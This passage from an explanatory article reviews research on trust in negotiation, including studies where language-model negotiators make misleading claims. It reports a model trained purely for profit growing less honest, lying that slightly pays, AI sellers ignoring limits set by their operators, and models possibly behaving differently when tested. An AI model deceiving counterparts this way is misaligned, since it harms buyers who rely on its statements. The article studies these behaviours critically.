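| A quarter three times, then matched | 32.6% | 3.6, 3.3, 2.6 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.7 |
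| Matched three times, then a quarter | 30.2% | 2.2, 2.4, 2.5 | 1.6, 1.9, 2.0 |

The best and worst results both came from sellers who followed a single rule throughout, while the two who changed their behaviour halfway fell in between. The results therefore depended on how much the seller gave, not on consistency by itself. The amount also affected how buyers saw the seller's intentions. Buyers who got only a quarter back became angrier and more convinced that the seller wanted the talks to fail, and the analysis suggests that both reactions contributed to the failures.

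The order of concessions mattered less than one might expect. The two sellers who changed course, one starting out stingy and the other generous, conceded similar amounts overall, and about as many of their negotiations failed. Buyers quickly forgave the seller who started out stingy. By the last round, their anger and doubts had fallen to about the level of buyers whose seller had started out generous.

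Many of these failures made no financial sense within the exercise. The buyer's alternative was to build a new factory for 30 million, and every buyer had a better offer than that by the second round. But Mertes and colleagues paid everyone 15 euros whatever the result, so that people wouldn't feel they had to agree, and this meant that walking away in anger lost them no money. The script also drew attention to the imbalance, because every counteroffer began with how much the buyer had conceded and how much the seller would concede in return. Fewer people would probably have walked away if their pay had depended on the result and the seller hadn't pointed out the imbalance.

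Buyers might walk away from a stingy AI less often than from a stingy shop assistant, since people in the Osaka experiment who bargained with an AI reported less anger than those who bargained with other people. But many of the buyers in Mertes and colleagues' study said afterwards that they had recognised the pattern in the seller's concessions. Recognising that the seller is following a formula evidently doesn't calm everyone, at least when they think a person chose it.

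When a concession comes can also change how people see the thing for sale. Kwon and Weingart (2004), in *Unilateral concessions from the other party*, compared immediate, gradual and delayed concessions by human negotiators, first in an imagined negotiation and then in a role-play. In the imagined negotiation, timing affected how much people thought the object was worth and how satisfied they were with the partner and the outcome.

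The other party also attributed the concession to either negotiating skill or outside constraints. This stated reason and the timing together shaped what people believed had caused the concession, and that belief affected their satisfaction. The role-play reproduced only some of these results. If they apply to the shop's AI, an instant drop from 500 to 430 could make the buyer wonder what is wrong with the bicycle, although the AI may respond instantly only because it never needs time to think.

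### Generous first offers

A negotiator can also earn goodwill before making any concession. Jeong, Minson and Gino (2020), in *In Generous Offers I Trust*, report four studies with 3,742 participants. In the first, the researchers posed as an ordinary buyer and wrote to 513 people selling used bicycles on the classified-ads site Craigslist. They offered about 59 percent of the list price to some sellers and 79 percent to others, and asked whether they could take a test ride and whether the bicycle had any problems.

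High offers got more replies than low ones. Among the sellers who replied, 46.1 percent of those who received a high offer agreed to a test ride without any security, compared with 32.1 percent of those who received a low one. The high offers also made these sellers more likely to admit that something was wrong with the bicycle (16.7 percent, compared with 6.9 percent).

These figures include a correction that Jeong and colleagues published after finding mistakes in how they had merged the study's data files. The Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Tempted by a Generous First Offer?*, uses the uncorrected numbers and gives the last figure as 1.3 percent instead of 6.9. The effect remains after the correction, but the difference in admissions is about 10 points rather than 15.

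Another reason to check this paper is that Francesca Gino is its third author. In June 2023, Harvard put her on leave and asked for the retraction of four articles she had co-written, over concerns about data tampering. She has denied wrongdoing. Some of her co-authors, including Julia Minson, then set up Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who collected the data for each study. According to its entry for this paper, Gino did not collect the data for any of the paper's four studies. This is reassuring, but the project publishes co-authors' answers without checking them.

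Letting a stranger ride off on a bicycle shows reliance but not necessarily trust, since a seller might do it just to keep a good customer happy. In the second study, which gives better evidence about trust, participants imagined selling a bicycle on Craigslist. Those who received high offers rated the buyer as more trustworthy and were far more willing to mention a hairline fracture in the frame and to take a cheque instead of cash.

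The later studies matter most for judging an AI. Jeong and colleagues told participants that the experimenter had assigned the first offers at random, so participants could learn nothing about the other person from the amount offered. They still behaved more trustingly after a generous offer. The effect disappeared only when participants had to explicitly acknowledge that the other side had no control over the amount.

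An AI's opening price may also come from a setting that somebody else chose. A buyer who knows this may not think about it, and may still treat an opening price of 440 as a friendly gesture. She might then mention that the only other shop wants 520, or that she needs the bicycle by tonight, and an AI built to get the best price for the shop could use either fact against her. However, none of these studies included a negotiator that participants were told was a machine, and people may be slower to read a bot's offer as kind.

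### Changing moods and steady offers

In 2013, Marwan Sinaceur and three colleagues kept the offers the same and varied the emotions expressed with them. Rice Business' *Unpredictable Negotiating Behavior Predictably Leads To More Concessions* describes their three experiments.

In one experiment, business students negotiated a joint venture face to face. One student in each pair followed a script with fixed proposals, and either acted angry throughout or switched between anger and happiness. Another experiment used a simulated opponent that sent angry and happy messages. According to Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations*, participants believed this opponent was real, although the experimenters controlled its behaviour. In the last experiment, people read about a negotiator who was either steadily angry or switched between anger and disappointment. In all three, the negotiator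 whose emotions changed got larger concessions.

The researchers suggest that people facing changing moods felt less in control of the outcome, and gave way to make a deal more likely and end the uncertainty. On this explanation, the buyer gives way because she can't tell what will happen next, which is nearly the opposite of trusting a steady record.

Even so, these results don't show that unpredictability destroys trust. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Madness and the Delicate Art of Exercising Power in Negotiating*, Sinaceur says that people who alternated also came across as nicer than those who were always angry, which is unsurprising, since they were angry less of the time. He also says that starting out happy works better than starting out angry, partly because people then reveal more. Steady anger is easy to improve on, so a comparison with steady calm would be a better test of the value of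 being predictable.

The tactic has limits even as a way to win concessions. The Rice article warns that it may not suit long relationships and probably won't work on someone who already has a good offer elsewhere. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) point out that participants in earlier research on anger in negotiation could not end the talks without a deal. In such an experiment, an opponent who would drive many people away can look very effective. They also cite evidence that people respond to an angry opponent by giving misleading information.

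The proposals in these experiments were steady and only the moods changed, so the results don't show that erratic prices win concessions. A buyer who sees prices of 440, 560 and 470 might also feel that she has lost control, and accept the next tolerable offer to end the negotiation. But she might just as easily wait for another offer of 440.

### Stubborn seller or expensive bicycle?

When a counterpart makes only small concessions, people tend to blame its character. *Misperceiving negotiation counterparts* reports several experiments in which people's behaviour depended heavily on their bargaining position, such as how good their alternatives were, but their counterparts explained it mainly by personality, such as how cooperative or agreeable the person was.

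The main reason is that a buyer can see that the seller hasn't moved but can't see that another customer has just offered him 480, so she knows little that would excuse him. Mertes and colleagues describe the same tendency, and their angry buyers may be an example. The seller had room to concede, since his reservation price was 12 million, but the buyers went further and concluded that he wanted the talks to fail.

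Two shops might each use an AI to sell a bicycle, with both AIs running the same code. In each round, the AI lowers its price by half the remaining distance to its floor, the lowest price it will accept. One shop's floor is 380, so its AI asks 500, 440, 410 and 395. The other shop paid more for its bicycle and has a floor of 480, so its AI asks 500, 490, 485 and 482.50. A customer who tried both would probably call the first AI accommodating and the second stubborn, although the only difference is what each shop paid for the bicycle.

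Blaming the AI's character would sometimes be right, though. A shop can tell its AI to concede very little to anybody, and that instruction works much like a stubborn temperament because it applies whatever the shop paid for the bicycle. The buyer has to separate this rule from the numbers the shop feeds into it, just as she would have to separate a person's temperament from their circumstances. A single negotiation rarely contains enough offers for her to do that. It would help if she could see several negotiations over bicycles with different costs and knew those costs.

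It is also unclear whether people make this error as often when they know the counterpart is software. They may find it easier to believe that a program is doing what its situation requires, which would fit the lower anger in Osaka. But Jeong and colleagues' participants kept reading good character into an offer after learning that it was random, so just telling a buyer that "prices are set automatically" might not change much.

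*Misperceiving negotiation counterparts* also warns that such judgements can be self-confirming. A buyer facing the AI described earlier, which always concedes half as much as she just did, might decide after a slow start that it is hostile and raise her next offer by only 4. The AI then comes down by 2, which looks like proof. If she then offers 2 more, it comes down by 1, and its shrinking steps now also suggest that it has reached its limit. Both conclusions are false, because the AI is only responding to the size of her own concessions. She could test for this rule by raising her offer by 20 and seeing whether the AI comes down by 10, but if she has guessed the rule wrong, she will have given away 20 for nothing.

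## What happens when an AI's words do not match its offers?

The bicycle buyer can't see the shop's limit, but she can check some of the AI's statements against its later offers. If it calls 480 its lowest price and then offers 465, either the claim was false or the limit has changed. The check can't confirm that a claim is true, because an AI that stays at 480 may still be bluffing.

A person can check whether an AI's offers fit the strategy it describes, the issues it says matter most to it, or its friendly tone, as well as its claims about price.

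### A smile with a selfish offer

In *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation* (Antos, De Melo and colleagues, 2011), 88 people each played twelve negotiation games against computer agents. In each game, the two sides divided three gold, three silver, three bronze and three iron coins. Both valued gold most, but the person preferred silver to iron and the agent preferred iron to silver, so both did better if the person took silver and the agent took iron. They took turns making offers for up to 15 rounds and got nothing if they failed to agree.

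Most of the agents had an animated face. Some smiled at every offer the person made, some looked angry at every offer, some kept a neutral expression, and some reacted to how generous the offer was.

After every three games, participants chose a partner for a trust game from the three agents they had just faced, which had used the same bargaining strategy but different expressions. Participants could hand over any number of the coins they had won, the experimenters tripled them, and the agent returned between a third and two thirds. The table shows how much more often people chose the smiling agent than the angry one.

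| Strategy | What the agent offered | Smiling minus angry, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | A single coin, never gold, every time | −25 |
| Balanced | The same fairly even split every time | −15.3 |
| Conceding | 3 points out of 72, then 6, then 9 and so on | −12.5 |
| Reciprocating | Slightly less than the person had just offered it | +25 |

Only the results for the selfish and reciprocating agents were statistically clear. Both fit the prediction that people would prefer an agent whose expression suited its behaviour, with anger suiting selfish or inflexible agents and smiles suiting generous or flexible ones. The balanced agent was generous but inflexible, and the conceding agent was selfish but flexible, so for these two a preference for either expression would have fitted the prediction.

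These choices may not reflect trust. A matching face helped an agent get chosen, but the agents' expressions had no effect on how many coins people handed over. People may also have avoided the smiling selfish agent because it was irritating to be smiled at by something that kept eleven of the twelve coins.

The expressions made little difference during the negotiations. Anger didn't win larger concessions, though it has in some experiments between people. But people bargained with the smiling selfish agent for about two rounds longer before they accepted its terms or gave up. Antos and colleagues think the smile suggested that the agent was willing to cooperate. If so, it misled people, because the agent was never going to offer more than one coin.

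They also suggest that the faces had so little effect because the strategies were predictable, so people learned nothing from an expression that they couldn't already tell from the offers. If so, a steady record of offers makes people pay less attention to tone. But the experiment had no unpredictable agent for comparison. And since people always chose between agents with the same strategy, it can't show whether they trust an agent that repeats its offer more than one that changes it.

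### Telling the other side what matters

An agent can also volunteer a statement that the other side can check. *Reducing Mistrust in Agent-Human Negotiations* describes a 2014 experiment with a software agent that negotiated over several issues. When the agent told people which issue mattered most to it and invited them to do the same, cynical and mistrustful people reached significantly more agreements with it.

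The agent's openness may have made these people less suspicious, but it could also have helped by showing them which trades to propose. If the shop's AI tells the buyer that price matters and delivery hardly does, she can offer 25 more for a delivered bicycle, and both sides gain 15. She doesn't have to trust the AI to try this. If it then demands 60 for delivery, she knows that its offer doesn't match its words.

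### Assistants that misdescribed themselves

In 2023, several students at Delft University of Technology wrote bachelor's theses on how an agent's description of its own strategy affects trust. The agents negotiated on the participant's behalf, so they were closer to an adviser than to a shop's AI. They proposed bids in an imaginary negotiation about who would do which kitchen tasks and how much pizza each side would get.

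Hasdemir (2023), in *The Effect of Different Explanations of Conceder Negotiation Style*, gave 30 people an agent that conceded more and more to the other side. Half read a true description of this strategy, while the other half read that the agent would accept nothing less than what they had asked for. Total trust scores on a short questionnaire averaged 24.3 with the true description and 21.7 with the false one.

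The thesis reports a p-value of 0.033, meaning that a gap this large would appear about 3 percent of the time if the descriptions made no difference. But its averages and standard deviations (4.8 and 2.0) give a p-value of about 0.06, so the evidence is weaker than the reported value suggests.

Even if the difference is real, people may have been reacting to disappointment rather than dishonesty, because the false description promised a tougher agent than they got. A better test would add a tough agent that describes itself as soft. Its description would be just as false, but the agent would do more for the user than it promised.

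Two of the other theses compared a true description of the agent's strategy with a neutral description that didn't mention it. Germanov (2023), in *How truthful explanation of a conceder negotiation agent affects human trust*, found no significant difference in trust for a conceding agent. *Negotiating task allocation in a team* (2023) made the same comparison for a hard-line agent and also found no significant difference. Experiments this small could easily miss a modest benefit from honesty.

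*Negotiation with the help of a negotiation agent* (2023) compared negotiation strategies and found that participants trusted the hard-line agent more than the conceding one. That makes sense when the agent is on one's own side, but a bicycle buyer probably wouldn't trust the shop's AI more for refusing to lower the price.

### What an exposed lie costs

The best evidence on how negotiators react to a proven lie comes from people bargaining with people. In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000) had 220 business students exchange messages and offers with the same partner over four ultimatum games. One student in each pair proposed how to divide $27, then $47, $25 and $13. The other could accept each offer or reject it and receive a small fixed payment instead.

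In many pairs the responder didn't know how much money there was, so the proposer could pretend there was less. After the second game, the experimenters told some of these responders the true amounts. All the players then played two more games, which they hadn't expected.

In the third game, responders accepted only 36 percent of offers from proposers they knew had lied, although those offers averaged half the money. They accepted 79 percent from proposers whose lies they hadn't discovered. Learning the amounts didn't by itself cause the drop, because responders who learned them and found that the proposer had been honest still accepted 77 percent. However, the 36 percent represents only four of 11 offers.

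Punishing the liars cost responders money, since anyone who rejected an even split of the $25 gave up $12.50 and got $5. Responders who had discovered a lie earned an average of $6.45 in the third game, compared with $11.05 for those who had been deceived without finding out. But about 20 percent of each group expressed doubts about what the proposer told them, so a firm that judged its AI by customers' complaints could miss this kind of reaction.

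To teach their partner a lesson before the fourth game, some responders may have rejected an offer in the third. Boles and colleagues reply that those who rejected in the third game earned slightly less in the fourth than those who accepted. That shows that the lesson didn't raise their earnings, but they may still have hoped it would. *Truth or Consequences* (2003) also found that people were substantially more likely to punish an action that hurt them if the other person had deceived them. *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments* (Croson, Boles and Murnighan, 2003) found that lies and empty threats changed both offers and responses, immediately and later on, although in most bargaining theory claims that nobody can verify shouldn't affect the result.

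It is unclear whether people would pay as much to punish a lying AI. They might be less angry with it, as people were in the Osaka experiment. Discovering the lie may also be more pleasant. Boles and colleagues' responders found out that they had been shortchanged, while the bicycle buyer learns that 480 wasn't final when the AI offers her 465.

Suppose the AI now says 465 is its final offer. By the counting rule, its one earlier false claim lowers the chance that this one is true from 50 to 33 percent, so she has good reason to trust it less. Accepting would gain her 55, and holding out for 450 would gain her at most 70, so she should hold out only if the chance that 465 is final is below 21 percent. Since that chance is 33 percent, she should still take the offer.

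### Honest agents that made people readier to deceive

People with their own agent can also respond by telling it to lie. Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, asked people how willing they were to use various tactics, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). The deception score combined misrepresentation, withholding information and strategic displays of negative emotion such as anger.

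In the first study, with 741 people, those who imagined programming an agent to negotiate for them were more willing to deceive than those who imagined negotiating themselves (scores of 4.17 and 3.86). More experienced negotiators were also somewhat more willing to deceive, mainly when they imagined negotiating themselves. The second study, with 173 people, again linked experience to deception. Scores were again higher for using an agent than for negotiating directly (4.00 and 3.74), but this difference could have been due to chance.

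In the third study, 190 people took part in a real negotiation. They first chose tactics for their own agent, then spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with an agent that supposedly belonged to another participant, and then chose their tactics again. Some faced a tough agent that opened by demanding nearly everything and conceded slowly, while others faced a fair one. Half of the agents of each type were polite and half were rude. For example, the rude fair agent replied "Well, so does your face!" when someone typed "Your offer sucks!"

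None of these agents lied, and all answered questions about their priorities honestly. Even so, people's willingness to deceive rose from 4.10 to 4.32 after they faced a tough agent, and fell from 4.30 to 3.99 after a fair one. The two changes differed significantly, but only the fall was statistically significant by itself. Mell and colleagues write that a tough opponent made people "much more willing" to have their agents lie, which overstates a rise of 0.22 that might be due to chance. Their results are better evidence that a fair opponent makes people less willing to deceive.

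The agents' manners had no clear effect. This study also included agents that were polite but tough and others that were rude but fair, and this mismatch between tone and offers didn't noticeably change people's willingness to deceive. In the coin game, a fitting expression did affect whom people chose to deal with again. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right.

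### Language models that misled each other

How often buyers meet false claims depends on how AI negotiators talk. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested five language models, each negotiating against a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller submitted a price and a message at the same time. Once the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask, they traded halfway between the two prices. In some conditions both knew each other's reservation prices, while in others one or both knew only a range.

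Another language model, which could see the true limits, rated each conversation on two scales from 0 to 4. For honesty about one's own limit, 0 meant lying outright, 1 making misleading but technically true statements, 2 withholding information without lying, and 4 being helpful even against one's own interest. For credulity, 0 meant ignoring the other side's claims, 2 assessing them critically, and 4 trusting them completely.

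The table covers negotiations in which the seller knew both limits and the buyer knew only her own. The last two columns give the buyer's average share of the surplus, first in these negotiations and then when both sides knew everything.

| Model | Seller's honesty | Buyer's credulity | Buyer's share, seller better informed | Buyer's share, both fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 70% | 52% |
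| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 69% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 66% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 59% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 58% | 56% |

The sellers were usually misleading and the buyers slightly too trusting, yet the buyers got more than half of the surplus. The same thing happened in reverse when the buyer knew more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side started from the most favourable end of the range it had been given. In about two thirds of cases, its first offer was beyond anything the other side could accept. The informed side made a more moderate first offer and conceded more.

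So an agent could believe too much of what it read and still bargain hard. When the experimenters removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed buyer lost about half of its advantage, while the uninformed seller kept nearly all of its advantage. A person who believed a seller's claims might not open with such low bids, so these results don't show that human buyers are safe.

The honesty scores are better suited to comparing experiments than to measuring honesty exactly. A second AI judge ranked the experiments in nearly the same order but distinguished lying from misleading differently. The only human check was by one of the researchers, on 20 negotiations.

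Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it only for its own profit. When they trained it as a seller, its honesty score fell by 0.44 with one training method and by 0.72 with another. With the second method, the average price was slightly above the buyer's reservation price, so buyers who made a deal lost money on average. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, by 13 and 28 percentage points.

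The researchers also trained one model to play both roles. In one example, its messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before training, but its offers went past the other side's limit. A customer who judged the model by its tone wouldn't have noticed the change.

Lying may help an agent a little even without such training. In *PieArena* (2026), language agents that lied more than their counterparts took a slightly larger share of the gains in the deals they reached. One extra lie per message was associated with a share about 3 percentage points larger. Agents with a better reputation than their counterpart got a smaller share, though that may be because taking a large share damages an agent's reputation.

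### When everything matches

The AI judges could compare a seller's claims with its real limit, but a buyer can compare them only with its offers. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller whose limit was $1.29 offered $1.95, about 51 percent more, as a "fair price". The message matches the offer, and only someone who knows the limit can see that the message is misleading. Likewise, the shop's AI chooses both its claims and its offers, so it could make them match by claiming that delivery costs the shop 40, when it costs 10, and then charging 40 for it.

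An AI can also withhold information without lying. In all three of Mell and colleagues' studies, people were more willing to withhold information (5.1 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale) than to misrepresent it (3.5 to 3.8). Comparing an AI's words with its offers does little to expose withheld information, because there is no statement to check.

Suppose the shop's AI announces that it will lower its price by 10 each round and stop at 450. It asks 500, then 490, and so on down to 450, where it stops as promised. It never mentions that the shop would accept 380, and the buyer doesn't ask. Every statement she can check is true, but she pays 70 more than the shop would have accepted.

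## How consistent are AI negotiators in practice?

A buyer who studies a shop's past offers assumes they came from one seller with settled habits. That may be wrong even if the shop has always used the same AI. *PieArena*, which tests language models on business-school negotiation cases, treats separate runs of a model as different individuals in a population. On that view, ten customers who dealt with the shop's AI met ten similar salespeople. How similar they were depends on settings that the shop controls and the customers can't see.

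### Chance, memory and language

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, giving every possible next piece a probability and then drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours more likely pieces. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities as they are, and at 0 it always takes the most likely piece. In between, it raises the odds of one piece against another to the power of one divided by the temperature.

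Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the shop's AI has a 60 percent chance of opening at 500 and a 40 percent chance of opening at 450, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, and it opens at 500 about 69 percent of the time. At 0.2, they become 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, and it opens at 500 about 88 percent of the time. At 0, it always opens at 500. Customers might call the same model, with the same instructions, erratic at one temperature and immovable at another.

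The temperature researchers choose therefore affects how consistent their agents look. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another negotiation test, sets the temperature to 0 and runs each case once. That is a sensible way to compare agents, but it can't show how much one agent varies from run to run.

Many agents also remember nothing from earlier negotiations. *Personality engineering with AI agents* counts this as an advantage, because an agent that has just faced a hostile counterpart starts the next negotiation as it started the last. But memory also helps people stay consistent. A shop assistant who told a customer on Monday that 480 was final will probably remember saying so on Tuesday. An AI whose memory lasts for only one session could offer the same customer 465 with no sign that anything had changed.

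The language of the negotiation can also affect how AI negotiators behave. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games between four models, all released by 2024. In the ultimatum game, the proposing model offered an average of 43.3 points out of 100 in English and 38.0 in Punjabi. The responding model accepted 93 percent of proposals in English and 84 percent in Gujarati. But when the models haggled over a price, language made no clear difference to how they split the surplus.

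The English games had no instruction about language, while the games in other languages included an instruction to "speak and bargain only in" that language, so the instruction may explain part of the gap. It can't explain why Punjabi offers were also lower than Hindi and Gujarati ones. When the researchers reworded the instruction, Punjabi offers remained the lowest, but their average ranged from 37.4 to 41.1 depending on the wording.

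### A different model under the same name

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models, all from 2025 or earlier, haggle as buyers and sellers over real products, including cars and electronics. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the average discount differed by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling, or about 75 on a bicycle listed at 500. When GPT-3.5 was the seller and the buyer varied, the discount differed by only 2.6 points. A customer who noticed a jump in a shop's prices after it switched models might wrongly attribute it to the shop's costs.

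A shop can also keep the same model and change the software around it. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this changed GPT-5.4's response to the same task. On its own, the model replied with a short message and one price, but inside the paper's negotiation software, which made it reason about the other side first, it proposed a contract with several terms.

A shop's AI may break even the limits that the shop sets. Some of Zhu and colleagues' sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost, although their instructions told them to reject such deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that more capable models more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. In *PieArena*, most models almost never accepted a deal worse than walking away, but ERNIE-4.5 avoided such deals only 95 percent of the time. So even if the shop's AI once sold a bicycle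 for 370, the shop's reservation price may have been 380.

### How bunched are the concessions?

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tried to measure how offers move within a negotiation. They fitted a curve to each party's offers:

*y*(*x*) = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the turn and *y* is the offer made on that turn. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. Four numbers fit it to a particular negotiator:

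- *d* is the middle of the curve, the figure around which the offers move.
- *b* is half the total distance they cover, so the offers stay between *d* − *b* and *d* + *b*.
- *a* is the pace. A larger value squeezes the movement into fewer turns, and a minus sign means that the offers fall, as a seller's do.
- *c* moves the steepest part earlier or later.

Suppose the shop's AI has *d* = 450, *b* = 50, *a* = −1 and *c* = −3. Over five turns, its asking prices are about 498, 488, 450, 412 and 402, with most of the drop around the third turn. If we halve *a* and *c*, the prices are about 488, 473, 450, 427 and 412, so they fall much more evenly.

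*Burstiness* describes the top speed of concession. On the curve, this speed is the absolute value of *a* times *b*, so it is 50 a turn in the first example and 25 in the second. Before multiplying, Shah and colleagues rescale *a* and *b* to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations in their data. Adding another model to the data could therefore change every negotiator's burstiness, and the values can't be compared with those from another study.

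The *Concession-Rigidity Index* describes how much of the negotiation falls outside the burst:

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*)

*T* is the number of turns, and 1.32/|*a*| is how many turns the steep part lasts. An index near 1 means the concessions come in one short burst, and an index near 0 means they are spread evenly. The index is 0.74 in the first example and 0.47 in the second. The constant 1.32 is correct if the steep part is where the negotiator moves at two thirds of top speed or more. The paper's own equation puts the boundary at half of top speed, which would make the constant 1.76.

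"Rigidity" is a misleading name for this index, because both of these sellers concede a lot. Elsewhere, the paper describes the index as the share of turns in which a negotiator refuses to move, which is a different quantity. It also describes *d* both as the centre of the offers and as the opening offer.

The negotiations were about a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer could pay $235,000. Each model negotiated with itself 100 times. The human results came from an earlier study. The table gives median results for negotiations in ordinary language.

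| Negotiator | Price | Buyer's burstiness | Buyer's CRI | Seller's burstiness | Seller's CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The models conceded in bursts as sellers, much as people did, but more evenly as buyers. GPT-4.1-mini conceded the most evenly of all the buyers and typically paid the lowest price the seller could accept. Its steadiness probably wasn't the reason for the low price, since the seller often revealed its limit early, against its instructions.

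Small differences in the table mean little because the negotiations lasted five or six turns on average. Quite different sets of four numbers can fit so few offers about equally well.

The spread of the final prices is easier to interpret. When the parties exchanged only numbers, the middle half of the human deals fell within a range of $900 or less, while the same range for each model was $1,600 to $2,100 wide. When they negotiated in ordinary language, the gap was smaller, with ranges of $1,000 to $1,700 for the human deals and $1,400 to $2,000 for the models. The human deals came from many different pairs of people, but each model was negotiating against itself with the same instructions. A single model's prices therefore varied at least as much as those of many different people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that software is naturally more consistent.

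### Steady for the wrong reason

Shah and colleagues also varied which side had the stronger position. In some versions the seller had plenty of interested buyers, and in others he needed to sell during a recession. GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six versions that included details of the house. A buyer could not have inferred the seller's situation from this consistent price, and would have been right to attribute it to the model's character rather than the seller's circumstances.

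Other models changed their prices for odd reasons. When o4-mini negotiated with a buyer in a strong position, the median price was $225,000 without details of the house and $235,000 with them. The details didn't change either side's limit, yet the buyer paid the most he could despite his stronger position. They did include what nearby houses had sold for, which could reasonably affect a price.

All four were small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, too few and too old to support the paper's claim that better models don't negotiate better. In *PieArena*, the newer GPT-5 took about 60 percent of the surplus when it haggled over a property with MBA students who had just finished a negotiation course.

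Newer models can still be consistent in unhelpful ways. In the simulated negotiations of *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), GPT-5.2 without extra software kept repeating one action, much like a simple hand-written program that never gives way. A DeepSeek model softened its position in 67 percent of runs but never reached a deal. Neither model behaved like the scripted negotiators that succeeded by conceding as time ran out.

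Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that AI agents could work out what the other side valued but often failed to use that knowledge. The agents' final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. If the shop's AI is like this, its past sale prices also partly reflect how bold other customers' opening offers were.

### The same total from different offers

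*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, presented in March 2026, compared 216 people with two language models from 2024 and a purpose-built program. Each game had three players, who each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other colour. Players took turns proposing swaps, with three turns each. The people were paid their gains in real money.

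The purpose-built program, a "Bayesian" agent, kept a list of what the other players' chips might be worth to them, crossed off values that didn't fit their decisions, and proposed the swap with the highest expected gain for itself. The table covers the games with three colours.

| Players | Share of the possible gains | Proposer's average gain per accepted swap | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted swaps |
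|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o gained nearly the same total. People mostly proposed even swaps that earned them a fair amount, but other people rejected these more often than copies of GPT-4o rejected each other's offers. GPT-4o usually got its offers accepted because it offered many chips for few. The Bayesian agents asked for a lot and were often rejected, but still gained the most.

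Which of these players was most consistent depends on the measure. GPT-4o's gains as proposer from accepted swaps varied less than people's (standard deviations of $0.84 and $1.32). But its ratio of chips offered to chips requested varied more than twice as much as theirs (0.95 and 0.39). Other players could see only the ratio, so GPT-4o would have looked more erratic to them than people did. Some of that variation was reasonable, because the private values changed from game to game.

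Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, made the most consistent proposals. About 90 percent of their offers were to swap one chip for one chip, which rarely led to a loss or a large gain. The researchers set the temperature to 0.5 for the main models partly because a lower setting might have made them repeat a narrow set of trades.

People played only with people, and each kind of AI played only with its own kind, so the experiment doesn't test whom anyone would trust. But it shows that an AI can match people's results without behaving as they would expect. A person used to equal trades might welcome GPT-4o's generosity or suspect that something was wrong with the chips.

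### Reliable at one thing and not another

*PieArena* compared 13 models on several kinds of reliability, and few did well on every one. GPT-5.2 got all its calculations right, while the older GPT-4.1 got 5 percent right. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the better negotiators but recorded its final deal in the required format only 68 percent of the time. When it failed, it had often added an explanation. Grok-4.1-Fast closed 96.5 percent of its deals, and ERNIE-4.5 closed 79 percent.

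The same model could also be much more honest in one setting than in another. o4-mini's lie rate was 6 percent in negotiations over several issues and 47 percent in those over price alone. The researchers suggest that haggling over a price leaves more room for claims nobody can check. Gemini 3 Pro, however, lied less when only price was at issue, with a rate of 24 percent in those negotiations and 40 percent overall. A buyer who found the shop's AI truthful when negotiating a package of bicycle, lock and delivery would therefore have little reason to expect the same when only the price was left.

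Adding planning software that tracked both sides' interests and set goals for each round also changed how often the models lied. GPT-4.1's lie rate rose from 33 to 46 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 27 to 19 percent. A shop that added such software to get better deals could unintentionally change how often its AI lies. All these figures come from tests, and a model that recognised a test might behave differently with a real customer.

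### Warm because somebody asked for it

An agent's manner may be steadier than its prices or its honesty. *Personality engineering with AI agents* argues that AI agents can hold an assigned persona better than people can. Human negotiators get tired or angry and react to the other side, while an AI can stay warm towards a hostile counterpart. It can also combine warmth with dominance, which people find hard to sustain. The article presents no new experiment to support this argument. It also notes that the same persona may produce different behaviour in different models, and that raising "warmth" from 60 to 70 may not have the same effect as raising it from 70 to 80.

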